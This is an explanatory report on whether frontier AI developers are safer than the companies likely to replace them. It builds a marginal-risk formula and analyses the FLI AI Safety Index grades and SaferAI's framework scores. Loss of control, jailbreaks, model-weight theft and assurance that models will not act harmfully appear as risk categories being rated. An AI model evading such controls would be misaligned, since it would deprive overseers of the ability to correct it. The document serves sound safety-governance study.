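# Comparing frontier AI developers' safety practices with those of their likely replacements

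## What a replacement-level baseline is

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. It can defend its work by arguing that if it stopped, someone less careful would take its place. A replacement-level baseline is the safety practice, and therefore the catastrophic risk, to expect from whoever would replace it. Catastrophic risk is the probability of very large-scale harm, such as mass casualties or a lasting loss of human control over AI.

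Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes this claim in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how it manages catastrophic risk. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the field's pace, and the more careful ones could no longer do their safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, though it relied on the argument in February 2026 when it dropped an earlier commitment to pause.

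Other companies reason similarly about how strict to be. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models when describing how they judge their own models' risk. OpenAI, for instance, reserved the right to adjust its protections if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protections, provided that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Lowering protections is a smaller step than leaving the field, but the argument for either depends on what other companies do, which a company cannot establish by describing its own good practice.

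### Replacement level in baseball

The idea of measuring against a substitute comes from sabermetrics, the statistical analysis of baseball. Baseball Prospectus (2013) credits the writer Bill James with the concept. According to Baseball-Reference's *WAR Comparison Chart*, Keith Woolner turned it into a statistic, Value Over Replacement Player (VORP), in 1995. The best-known such statistic today is Wins Above Replacement (WAR), which Chance's *There Is No Avoiding WAR* (2014) defines as the wins a player contributes beyond what his team would expect from a replacement player.

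A replacement player is someone a team could get quickly and cheaply, such as a player another club has released or a call-up from the minor leagues. Tom Tango, another baseball statistician, defines replacement level as the talent a team could get for the minimum salary or by giving up very little in a trade, according to The Hardball Times' *The “R” in WAR*. Sports Illustrated's *What's His VORP?* (2004) uses Woolner's statistic to calculate that the San Francisco Giants were 114.6 runs better in 2003 with Barry Bonds in left field than they would have been with a cheap replacement.

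Why not measure players against zero, or against the league average? Both give odd results, because better players tend to play more.

Measuring a player's value from zero gives him credit largely for playing often. Baseball Prospectus compares Pablo Sandoval, who hit very well over 442 turns at bat in 2012, with Michael Young, who hit poorly over 651 that year. Counting runs from zero puts Young slightly ahead, 65.2 to 64.7. That ranking makes sense only if the batter who took Sandoval's 209 missing turns would have hit about as badly as a typical pitcher, and no major league team has to use a hitter that weak.

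Measuring players against the average can cause the opposite error, undervaluing below-average players who play often. Dave Cameron gives an example in FanGraphs' *Why Replacement Level?*. Zack Cozart, a regular in the 2012 season, finished 8.1 runs below average over 600 turns at bat, while Danny Worth, a reserve, finished only 2.9 below over 90. These totals make Worth look more valuable, even though he was about 3.2 runs below average per 100 turns at bat and Cozart only about 1.4. Cozart's total is worse only because he was good enough to play every day and so batted far more often.

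Replacement level avoids both errors, though exactly where it lies is partly a convention. Baseball-Reference's *WAR Explained* notes that in March 2013 the site lowered its replacement level from .320 to .294 after discussions with FanGraphs. The figure is the share of games that a team made up entirely of replacement players would win. With 30 teams playing 162 games each, the change raised the total credit available to players in a season from about 875 wins to about 1,000, without any change in how they played.

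When the idea is applied to AI developers, the quantity compared is risk instead of runs, so a developer does well by adding less than its replacement would. The comparison also has to hold the amount of activity fixed, just as Keith Woolner defined VORP as a player's contribution beyond a replacement's "given the same amount of playing time". Otherwise, a reckless company that trains one small model could look safer than a careful company serving hundreds of millions of people, because it may create less risk in total.

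Two further differences are harder to deal with. A baseball team must send somebody to bat, so the replacement takes all of the missing player's turns, but nobody is obliged to take over an AI developer's work. Baseball also has a huge supply of substitutes. Baseball Prospectus sets replacement level at the point where available players outnumber the places for them, so the replacement is well below average by definition. Only a few companies can train frontier models, and they are already doing it. The replacement for one of them may be a mix of its rivals, and any claim that this mix would be less careful than the company it replaces needs evidence, because the definition doesn't guarantee it.

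### The formula

The absolute risk of a developer's activity is its risk compared with that activity not happening at all. Marginal risk is the risk the developer adds, given what other developers do or would do. Williams and colleagues point out that absolute risk is harder to measure, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context. They also note that people can sometimes meaningfully compare two risks without knowing the size of either.

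Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Whether those risks are unavoidable is a large part of what needs testing. The filled share measures this as the fraction of a developer's activity that others would take over, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it).

With these terms the calculation is short:

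contribution = R_D − (f × R_R)

R_D is the risk from the developer, R_R is the risk from the replacement doing the same activity, and f is the filled share. The contribution is positive if the developer's presence increases the world's risk and negative if it reduces that risk.

In an invented example, a developer's work adds 1.0 percentage point to the probability of a catastrophe over some period. Its replacements would add 1.5 points if they did all of the same work, but they would take over only 80% of it if the developer stopped. The risk without the developer is therefore 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 points, and the developer's contribution is 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2 points, which means it lowers total risk by 0.2 points. Its absolute risk is still 1.0 point, and everyone who lives with the technology is exposed to all of it.

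Rearranging the formula shows where the result comes from:

contribution = (1 − f) × R_D − f × (R_R − R_D)

The left-hand term is the risk that would disappear because nobody picks up part of the work, here 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.2 points. The right-hand term is the extra risk from handing the rest to someone less careful, here 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 points. The developer's defence succeeds only if the extra risk is larger than the risk that would disappear. The two are equal when the filled share is two thirds (1.0 divided by 1.5). At a filled share of 60%, the contribution becomes 1.0 − 0.9 = +0.1 points, so the developer now makes the world more dangerous, even though its rival and its safety record haven't changed.

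A developer can therefore be more careful than its replacement and still add risk. If the replacement would fill 80% of the developer's work, it has to be more than 25% riskier than the developer for the same amount of work before the developer's presence reduces risk. If the replacement is at least as careful as the developer, the developer's presence cannot reduce risk, whatever share of the work would be filled.

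Outsiders can at least partly observe the practice gap, which is the difference between a developer's safety practice and its replacement's on a stated scale, such as a rating out of 100. The formula requires the difference in risk, which the practice gap alone doesn't determine. A 20-point gap might mean that the replacement is twice as dangerous or barely more dangerous.

The formula also assumes that risks add up and that rivals' behaviour stays fixed. The first assumption is doubtful because, as Williams and colleagues note, people could combine two models with slightly different abilities to do more harm than either model allows alone. The second is doubtful too, since a developer's presence may push its competitors to move faster or to copy its precautions. Either effect would need its own term in the formula.

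### Four baselines, four questions

Replacement level is one of several possible baselines. To extend the hypothetical example, suppose that the average frontier developer would add 0.9 points by doing the same work, and that a regulator tolerates no more than 0.1.

| Baseline | Question it answers | Result in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| No activity | How much danger does the developer's work create? | 1.0 points |
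| Industry average | Is the developer more careful than its peers? | No: 0.1 points worse |
| External standard | Is the work safe enough? | No: 0.9 points over the limit |
| Replacement | Would the world be safer if the developer stopped? | No: 0.2 points more dangerous |

These answers are consistent with each other. The developer in the table is a little like Cozart in being below average but better than the replacement. It is a mistake to answer one question with the figure for another, such as responding to a complaint that a model is unsafe by saying that a rival's is worse.

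The no-activity baseline suits a person who bears the risk and has no say in it. Anthropic accepts that this baseline still matters alongside the marginal comparison. Its policy commits the company to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company's marginal contribution is limited. The industry average suits a customer or job-seeker choosing among existing companies. It is less useful for predicting what would happen if one of them left, because the work might not go to an average company.

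An external standard does not depend on how competitors behave. Most dangerous industries are held to such standards, and Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading its regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Frontier AI companies have partly moved away from external standards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised clauses at OpenAI and Anthropic that let each company judge its protections against its competitors' practices, because such clauses tie standards to what the industry does rather than to a level of risk. Williams and colleagues add that if every company measures itself against the others, small increases in risk that each finds acceptable can accumulate.

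Analysts use other baselines for particular models, such as human performance on a task, an earlier year's models, or a company's own previous release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing models whose weights anyone can download with the tools and proprietary models already available, since a release that only repeats cheap and accessible abilities adds little risk. It also warns that a release-day comparison does not settle how much harm the model could cause later. These baselines all describe what exists now or existed before, while the replacement baseline is a forecast of what would exist if one company were gone. It is therefore the only one of the four in the table that fits the developer's claim, but it is also the hardest to check.

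### What there is to compare

Much of the public evidence about safety practice starts from documents that the companies write. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with one by October 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour. The frameworks differ in how they define levels of risk, how often they require tests, and what the company promises to do if a model turns out to be dangerous, so an outsider can learn rather little from the fact that a company has one.

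Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protections. One of Anthropic's thresholds applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The protections include safeguards, which are technical measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help or taking harmful actions. A common example is a classifier, a separate program that screens requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Companies also need security against theft, because a thief who copies a model can run it without its owner's safeguards.

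A developer publishes a system card with a new model to describe the tests it ran and the protections it put in place. Anthropic now also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which cover its models together. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcome the reports for adding an overall assessment of risk and the company's reasons for going ahead, but note that they still rest largely on self-reporting. A framework contains promises and a system card contains a company's account of its own tests, so neither is independent evidence of what the company does.

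### The order of the comparison

Testing the developer's claim means finding a value for each term in the formula, with evidence that does not come from the developer alone. The work has a natural order, because each step needs the result of the one before:

1. Read the external ratings of the developer and its rivals, chiefly the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks.
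2. Check those ratings against measured safeguards and against what the companies have actually done.
3. Combine ratings that disagree into one estimate of each company's practice, with a margin of error.
4. Work out which companies would take over the developer's activity, and how much of it. This gives the filled share.
5. Set the level of practice to expect from that mix of companies. The difference from the developer's own level is the practice gap.
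6. Convert the practice gap into a difference in risk, separately for each risk pathway (a single route to catastrophe, such as misuse for biological weapons, theft of a model, or loss of control).
7. Put the values into the formula, as ranges and not single numbers, and see whether the sign of the answer survives.
8. Decide what an answer of that quality can justify, which is partly an ethical question.

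## Reading the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fourth edition of a report card on AI companies' safety practices. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other powerful technologies. The first edition, published in November 2024, graded six companies, and two more editions followed in July and December 2025. The Summer 2026 edition came out in July and covers nine companies. The calculations in later sections use its scores.

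The index suits the first step of the comparison because reviewers ask the same questions about a developer and many of the companies that might replace it. They also grade against fixed descriptions of good and bad practice, not on a curve, so a company can come first and still do badly. This happened in Summer 2026, when the highest overall score was 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+.

### How the institute makes a grade

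The institute chose nine companies, mainly by the capability of their models. Its staff used the 11 April 2026 rankings from Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, and considered which companies were still investing in frontier systems. They also required at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. The nine are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Elon Musk's company xAI, the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and the French company Mistral. DeepSeek kept its place even though it had no model in the top ten at the time. Amazon and Microsoft are not on the list, so readers who expect them to take over part of a rival's work will need other evidence.

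The staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators for each company. An indicator is a specific practice or outcome, such as whether the company lets outsiders test a model before release. The institute groups the indicators into six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What the evidence covers | Share of the overall score per indicator, at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, by the company and by outsiders | 2.8% |
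| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarks, incidents, military use | 1.9% |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | The quality of the company's published policy on catastrophic risk | 4.2% |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans, monitoring and research for controlling much more capable AI | 4.2% |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure and protection for whistleblowers | 4.2% |
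| Information sharing | 10 | Openness about models and incidents, and positions on public policy | 1.7% |

The staff stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Most of it is public: system cards, research papers, policy documents, benchmark results and news reports. To fill gaps, the institute sent every company a 35-question survey in April, with questions about whistleblowing policies, outside testing and the use of unreleased models inside the company. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had answered the survey for the previous edition. For the safety frameworks domain, the institute took the indicators and some of the evidence from SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ratings of companies' frameworks.

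The staff then sorted the evidence into grading sheets and sent them to seven outside reviewers, all volunteers. Five are professors who work on AI: David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng. The others are Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise.

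Each reviewer gives a company one letter grade per domain, with no grades for individual indicators. The institute sets no weights within a domain, so one reviewer can treat an indicator as decisive while another ignores it. The institute converts the letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, and so on down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

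Each domain counts for one sixth of a company's overall score, so an indicator tends to matter more when its domain has fewer indicators. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. If reviewers weighed the indicators within each domain equally, whistleblowing would account for 12.5% of the overall score, and a company's own tests for dangerous capabilities would account for 2.8%. The reviewers' real weights are unknown, but a reader who cares mainly about catastrophic risk would be unlikely to choose those proportions, and can reweight the domains.

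### The scores

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
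| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The institute's written findings differ from this table in two places, and the table is more reliable in both. The findings give C- as the highest grade for existential safety, but the highest in the table is D+, which the institute repeats in its results for that domain. One passage also gives OpenAI an overall grade of C+ instead of the C in the table.

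The index's letter grades are consistent with a rule that a company receives a grade only if its score reaches that grade's full value. Under that rule, Anthropic is 0.04 points short of a B-, xAI is 0.05 short of a D-, and an F can stand for any average below 0.7. The institute publishes exact numbers only for the overall scores, and estimates of those scores based on the domain letters will be too low. Anthropic's six letters, for example, average 2.55, but its overall score is 2.66. Reweighting the domains would require their exact averages, which are not published.

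The companies fall into two groups, with Meta in between. The top three score within 0.65 points of each other. Meta scores 0.69 below Google DeepMind, the lowest of the three, and the remaining five score within 0.55 of each other. A developer's lead over its replacement therefore depends heavily on which company would replace it. Anthropic scores 0.38 points above OpenAI but 2.01 above xAI.

It also matters which domains a lead comes from. Anthropic and OpenAI have the same letter grades in risk assessment and existential safety, though the institute says OpenAI is slightly ahead in risk assessment. Anthropic's advantage comes from the other four domains, with about three fifths of it from governance and information sharing. Grades in those two domains may well indicate something about how a company would behave under pressure. But they bear less directly than risk assessment grades on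 whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

The reviewers' comments help to explain what the grades measure in practice.

In **existential safety**, reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the three leading companies. Those companies scored higher than the rest because they had done more relevant research and had supported outside researchers. The gap between a D+ and an F in this category mostly reflects research output, not whether a company has a plan.

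In **current harms**, the grades depend on a company's record as well as its models' test results. Google DeepMind received a C and xAI an F, although both averaged 0.87 on HELM Safety and 0.77 on AIR-Bench, two Stanford safety benchmarks on which 1 is the best possible score. Reviewers cited reports that people had used xAI's Grok to produce sexual images of children on a large scale. Alibaba Cloud had the best HELM Safety result, 0.98, but received a C-. The institute had no benchmark results for Meta's model, Muse Spark, so Meta's D- must be based on other evidence. One reviewer pointed to a $375 million penalty against the company in a case about children's safety. Anthropic received the highest grade in the domain, but reviewers criticised its military work, including a reported link between its Claude model and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor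 denied that link.

The main division in **safety frameworks** is whether a company has published one. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have only signed general commitments that others drafted, for which reviewers gave them little credit. Reviewers judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed but criticised Anthropic and other leading companies for weakening earlier pledges to pause.

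In **governance**, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Reviewers also looked at whether companies followed their policies. They marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops a former employee from criticising the company.

### One indicator, from evidence to grade

The indicator "pre-deployment external safety testing" shows how much of a grade is evidence and how much is judgement. The institute asks whether outside experts could test a model before its release, and how independent they were. Its staff looked at who the testers were, what access they had, who paid them, and whether they could publish their findings.

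| Company and model | Outside testers in the evidence | Terms of the testing | Grade for the whole risk assessment domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | The UK AI Security Institute | Testers may publish after company review; no details on financial ties | C+ |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | UK and US government institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and others | Up to three weeks of continuous access; OpenAI must approve what testers publish about the pre-release period | C+ |
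| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Up to three weeks of continuous access; Google pays testers and publishes its own summary | C+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Eight firms, including Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio | No details on financial ties or freedom to publish | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None specified | None specified | D- |
| Z.ai, GLM 5 | None, according to Z.ai's survey answer | Not applicable | F |
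| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | No public mention | Not applicable | F |

The timing of outside testing is further evidence. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished after its staff were already using the model widely. Meta's outside tests finished before its staff were using the model widely. For Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the evidence is not enough to tell which came first.

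On this indicator alone, Anthropic did not clearly do better than Meta. Meta had eight outside testers to Anthropic's one, and one reviewer remarked on Anthropic's "minimal external footprint". But Anthropic's tester was a government institute, which has less reason to please a company than a contractor does. The grading sheet has no rule for weighing one government institute against several contractors, so each reviewer has to decide.

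The reviewer then has to combine this evidence with the other five indicators. Two of those barely separate the companies. The institute found no company that had commissioned an independent review of its safety evaluations. The second is human uplift trials, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the AI's help. No company had run one on the model under review, though Anthropic had run such trials on an earlier model and outside researchers had included an earlier Google model in one. The other three indicators are the company's tests for dangerous capabilities, its methods for drawing out everything a model can do, and its rewards for outsiders who find flaws.

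The institute gives reviewers a short description of each letter grade. In risk assessment, a C means partial assessments of uneven quality, little external input, and serious harms that are mostly under control. A D means fragmented and weak assessments, no external review, and poor control of serious harms. Each description combines several qualities, so a company may not fit any of them exactly. Meta received a D+ despite having eight outside testers, so its reviewers must have given more weight to something else or doubted that the testers' work counted as external review. One gap they mentioned was that Meta had not tested for manipulation.

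Anthropic's C+ means that its reviewers' grades averaged at least 2.3 and less than 2.7. One sixth of that average, between 0.38 and 0.45 points, goes into its overall score of 2.66. If all the reviewers gave the six indicators equal weight, a full-letter improvement in Anthropic's outside testing would raise its overall score by one thirty-sixth of a point, or about 0.03.

Outsiders can check the evidence and the averaging of grades, but not how a reviewer turns several pages of evidence into a letter grade.

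### Changes since Winter 2025

The top three developers barely moved between the December 2025 edition and this one. Anthropic kept its C+ and Google DeepMind its C. OpenAI's score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28, but that crossed the 2.3 boundary and lowered its grade from a C+ to a C. If four reviewers graded a domain and one of them marked OpenAI down by a full letter, its overall score would fall by about 0.04, more than the entire change between editions.

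Grades changed more among the lower-ranked companies. xAI and DeepSeek fell from a D to an F, and Z.ai fell from a D to a D-. Alibaba Cloud stayed at a D-. Meta was the only company to improve its letter grade, from a D to a D+. It rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Mistral was new to the index.

The lower half of the table matters more to the replacement argument than OpenAI's change in letter grade. In December, xAI ranked just behind the three leaders. Seven months later it was in the failing group, so a developer that named xAI as its likely replacement could claim a wider gap without improving its own practices.

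Some of this movement may come from changes in the index rather than in the companies' safety practices. The institute added two indicators to the current harms domain, one on serious incidents and one on military use, and Trager joined the panel. xAI also stopped answering the survey, so reviewers had less information to give it credit for. The institute kept the other 35 indicators, so the editions are broadly comparable, but small changes between them deserve little weight.

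### What the scores leave out

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify what companies say about themselves and has to assume that their official reports are true. Outside reviewers did the grading, but much of the material they graded came from the companies. This is the index's most serious weakness for a comparison that does not rely on companies' own accounts of their practices.

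The institute also admits that it has trouble distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice, because a company that does careful work in private will look much like one that does none. The index therefore probably exaggerates the gap between the American leaders and the companies that disclose little, though nobody can say by how much. Reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing information. On governance at DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers either.

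Disclosure doesn't always help a company. OpenAI disclosed that its outside tests finished late, and the institute urged it to assess the risks of internal use before that use begins. The evidence doesn't include the timing of outside tests at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and neither company received that criticism.

The index almost entirely omits one important practice, the protection of model weights, which are the files a thief would need to run a stolen model. Companies rarely reveal how they protect weights, so the institute doesn't grade it. The institute looks instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models, which is a separate issue. A high score is therefore very little evidence about the risk of theft.

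The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, which may help them be frank but also means the scores are published without a margin of error. Readers can't tell whether seven experts broadly agreed that Anthropic deserved a B in governance or whether the B is the average of an A and several Cs. Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud is certainly too small to mean anything, but readers can't tell whether Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI is large compared with the disagreement among reviewers.

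The evidence also goes out of date quickly. The institute discusses Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the index's introduction, but the reviewers' evidence concerned the older Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

Finally, the Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI policy as well as grading companies. In its two-page summary, it describes the index as a way to put reputational pressure on companies to meet higher standards. One of the ten information-sharing indicators records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. A company could decline to sign because it thinks a ban is bad policy, which would not make its models more dangerous. Two other indicators in the same domain cover a company's stance on AI regulation and whether it answered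 the institute's own survey.

If the reviewers are stricter than other experts would be, they probably mark every company down. That would make a C+ less alarming but have less effect on the gaps between companies. The policy indicators could affect those gaps, because reviewers credited Anthropic with generally positive engagement on regulation and described OpenAI and Google DeepMind as more hostile to it. But based on the letter grades, the whole information-sharing domain, which contains those indicators, accounts for only about 0.1 points of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, and most of its indicators aren't about policy. Removing the domain would narrow the lead without reversing it.

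## Reading SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

SaferAI scores each company's safety framework on 65 criteria and publishes every score, whereas the AI Safety Index gives the framework a single letter grade. SaferAI's ratings come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which Lily Stelling and five colleagues at SaferAI published in December 2025 and revised in March 2026. They scored the twelve companies that had kept a promise, made around the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, to publish a framework.

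Of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, only five are among the twelve that SaferAI rates: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The other four had no framework to score. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) made the Seoul promise but did not publish a framework, and Alibaba and DeepSeek never made the promise. A missing score is not a score of zero, so comparing a developer with one of these four requires other evidence. SaferAI also rates Amazon and Microsoft, which the Future of Life Institute leaves out.

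### How SaferAI makes a score

The criteria come from a 2025 proposal for managing AI risk the way industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking manage theirs. Stelling and her colleagues describe this standard as aspirational. Those industries have had decades to develop their methods, so low scores for AI companies partly reflect how new the field is.

The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the overall score:

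- **Risk identification** covers how a company finds dangers, including ones nobody has listed yet, and how it works out the steps by which each could cause harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers how much risk the company will accept, which measurements would warn that a model is approaching that limit, and how strong the protections must then be.
- **Risk treatment** covers the protections themselves and the monitoring that shows whether they still work.
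- **Risk governance** covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, and who checks that the company follows its own rules.

SaferAI scores each criterion at 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the subject, 50% means it has a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% means the approach could hardly be better. Firm language such as "we will" scores higher than optional language such as "we may consider". SaferAI weights the criteria within each dimension by how important it thinks they are.

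One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the dimensions and another for governance. Two more then checked every score for consistency between companies. SaferAI publishes the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, along with the weights. A reader who thinks a score is wrong can change it and recalculate the total, which the Future of Life Institute's confidential grades don't allow.

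### What earns 10%, 50% or 90%

A risk tolerance is the most risk that a company is willing to accept. One criterion is whether the framework states a tolerance, at least in words, for every type of risk it covers. No company scored 90% on this criterion, but one did on a criterion about using outside auditors, so the two criteria together illustrate most of the scale.

| Score | Stating a risk tolerance in words | Using outside auditors |
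|---|---|---|
| 10% | Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it | Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI say they may draw on outside expertise, but do not commit to an audit |
| 50% | xAI sets a limit for misuse (more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage) but none for loss of control | OpenAI requires outside checks on its security and safeguards, but not on whether it follows its framework |
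| 75% | Meta lists the catastrophic outcomes it must try to prevent in each area of risk | Anthropic commits to a review about once a year, limited to whether it followed procedure |
| 90% | No company | G42 commits to annual external audits of its compliance and to seeking outside advice on its assessments |

Meta's list includes, for example, widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud, but it doesn't specify how likely such an outcome would have to be before Meta held a model back. SaferAI uses two further criteria to rate how well companies specify that probability, and no company scores above 10% on either. Its example of a complete statement of risk tolerance is a chance of less than 1% a year of causing more than $500 million in economic damage. On all the risk tolerance criteria combined, Meta scores highest, at 22%, and Anthropic scores 7%.

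The frameworks' lack of numerical risk tolerances is a particular problem for the replacement argument, which depends on R_D and R_R, the risks from the developer and from its replacement. If companies published these tolerances, outsiders would at least know how much risk each company was prepared to accept. At present, they have to estimate R_D and R_R from descriptions of procedure.

A judgement on one criterion can decide which of two companies scores higher. Stating a tolerance in words counts for about 2.3% of the overall score, so Meta's 65-point advantage over Google DeepMind on this criterion adds 1.5 points to Meta's overall lead. That is more than Meta's lead over Google DeepMind in the main results.

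### The results

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
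| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

G42 is based in the United Arab Emirates, Naver in South Korea and Cohere in Canada. Magic is an American start-up that builds coding models. None of these four is a likely replacement for a leading frontier developer, so the most relevant rows for the comparison are those for the five frontier companies and for Microsoft and Amazon.

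Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI comes mostly from governance. Anthropic has a named executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves training and deployment decisions, and a trust outside the board of directors that receives its safety reports. OpenAI scores higher on identifying and analysing risks, and giving those two dimensions more weight than governance could easily put it ahead.

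The 18-point gap between Anthropic and xAI comes mainly from governance and risk treatment, where xAI scores 5% and Anthropic 41%. xAI's framework describes some dangers quite well but commits the company to very little in response. The two companies score equally on risk analysis and are close on risk identification. xAI even sets out five steps by which someone could use AI to develop a biological or chemical weapon, which Stelling and her colleagues consider the best published example of its kind.

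SaferAI gives no margin of error, but some scores in the study's text differ from those in its appendix, which gives some indication of how much of a gap could be noise. OpenAI's score for outside auditors is 50% in one and 75% in the other, and xAI's score for naming who is responsible for each risk is 25% in one and 75% in the other. These differences don't change any company's overall score by more than one point. Overall scores therefore seem fairly stable, but a lead of one or two points means little, and a score on a single criterion is worth checking against the quotation behind it.

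### Scores for three kinds of protection

Risk treatment is the dimension most relevant to whether a catastrophe would happen. It includes separate scores for three kinds of protection, each roughly matching a risk pathway: security measures against model theft, safeguards against misuse, and what SaferAI calls assurance processes, which are ways to show that a model will not itself act harmfully.

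| Company | Security against theft | Safeguards against misuse | Assurance against loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 40% | 14% |
| OpenAI | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 40% | 22% |
| Meta | 10% | 25% | 8% |
| xAI | 0% | 19% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 49% | 25% | 5% |
| Amazon | 74% | 25% | 10% |

The security scores partly make up for a gap in the AI Safety Index, which doesn't grade how companies protect model weights. Companies also rank differently on security than they do overall. Amazon trails Anthropic by 16 points overall but leads it by 34 on security, because Amazon describes its security systems in nearly three pages and names the encryption standards it uses. Anthropic gives comparable detail only for its less dangerous models. For more dangerous ones, it mostly describes the results it wants to achieve. xAI says it has adopted appropriate security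 standards but doesn't say what they are.

The companies differ less on misuse, and none of their frameworks sets a measurable target for safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards).

The scores for loss of control are lower still, with a median of 6% across the twelve companies. OpenAI scores highest because it lists what it would want to demonstrate, for instance that a model cannot carry out tasks on its own. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mainly say they intend to develop methods. OpenAI's 16-point lead over Anthropic reflects how the two companies describe unfinished research, so it is not evidence that OpenAI controls its models better.

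### The peer ceiling

SaferAI also calculates a peer ceiling, the score a company would get by adopting the best provision any of the twelve companies has on each criterion. The researchers combine the highest score on each criterion using the usual weights. A framework that reached this ceiling would include G42's external audits, Meta's list of unacceptable outcomes and Amazon's security measures.

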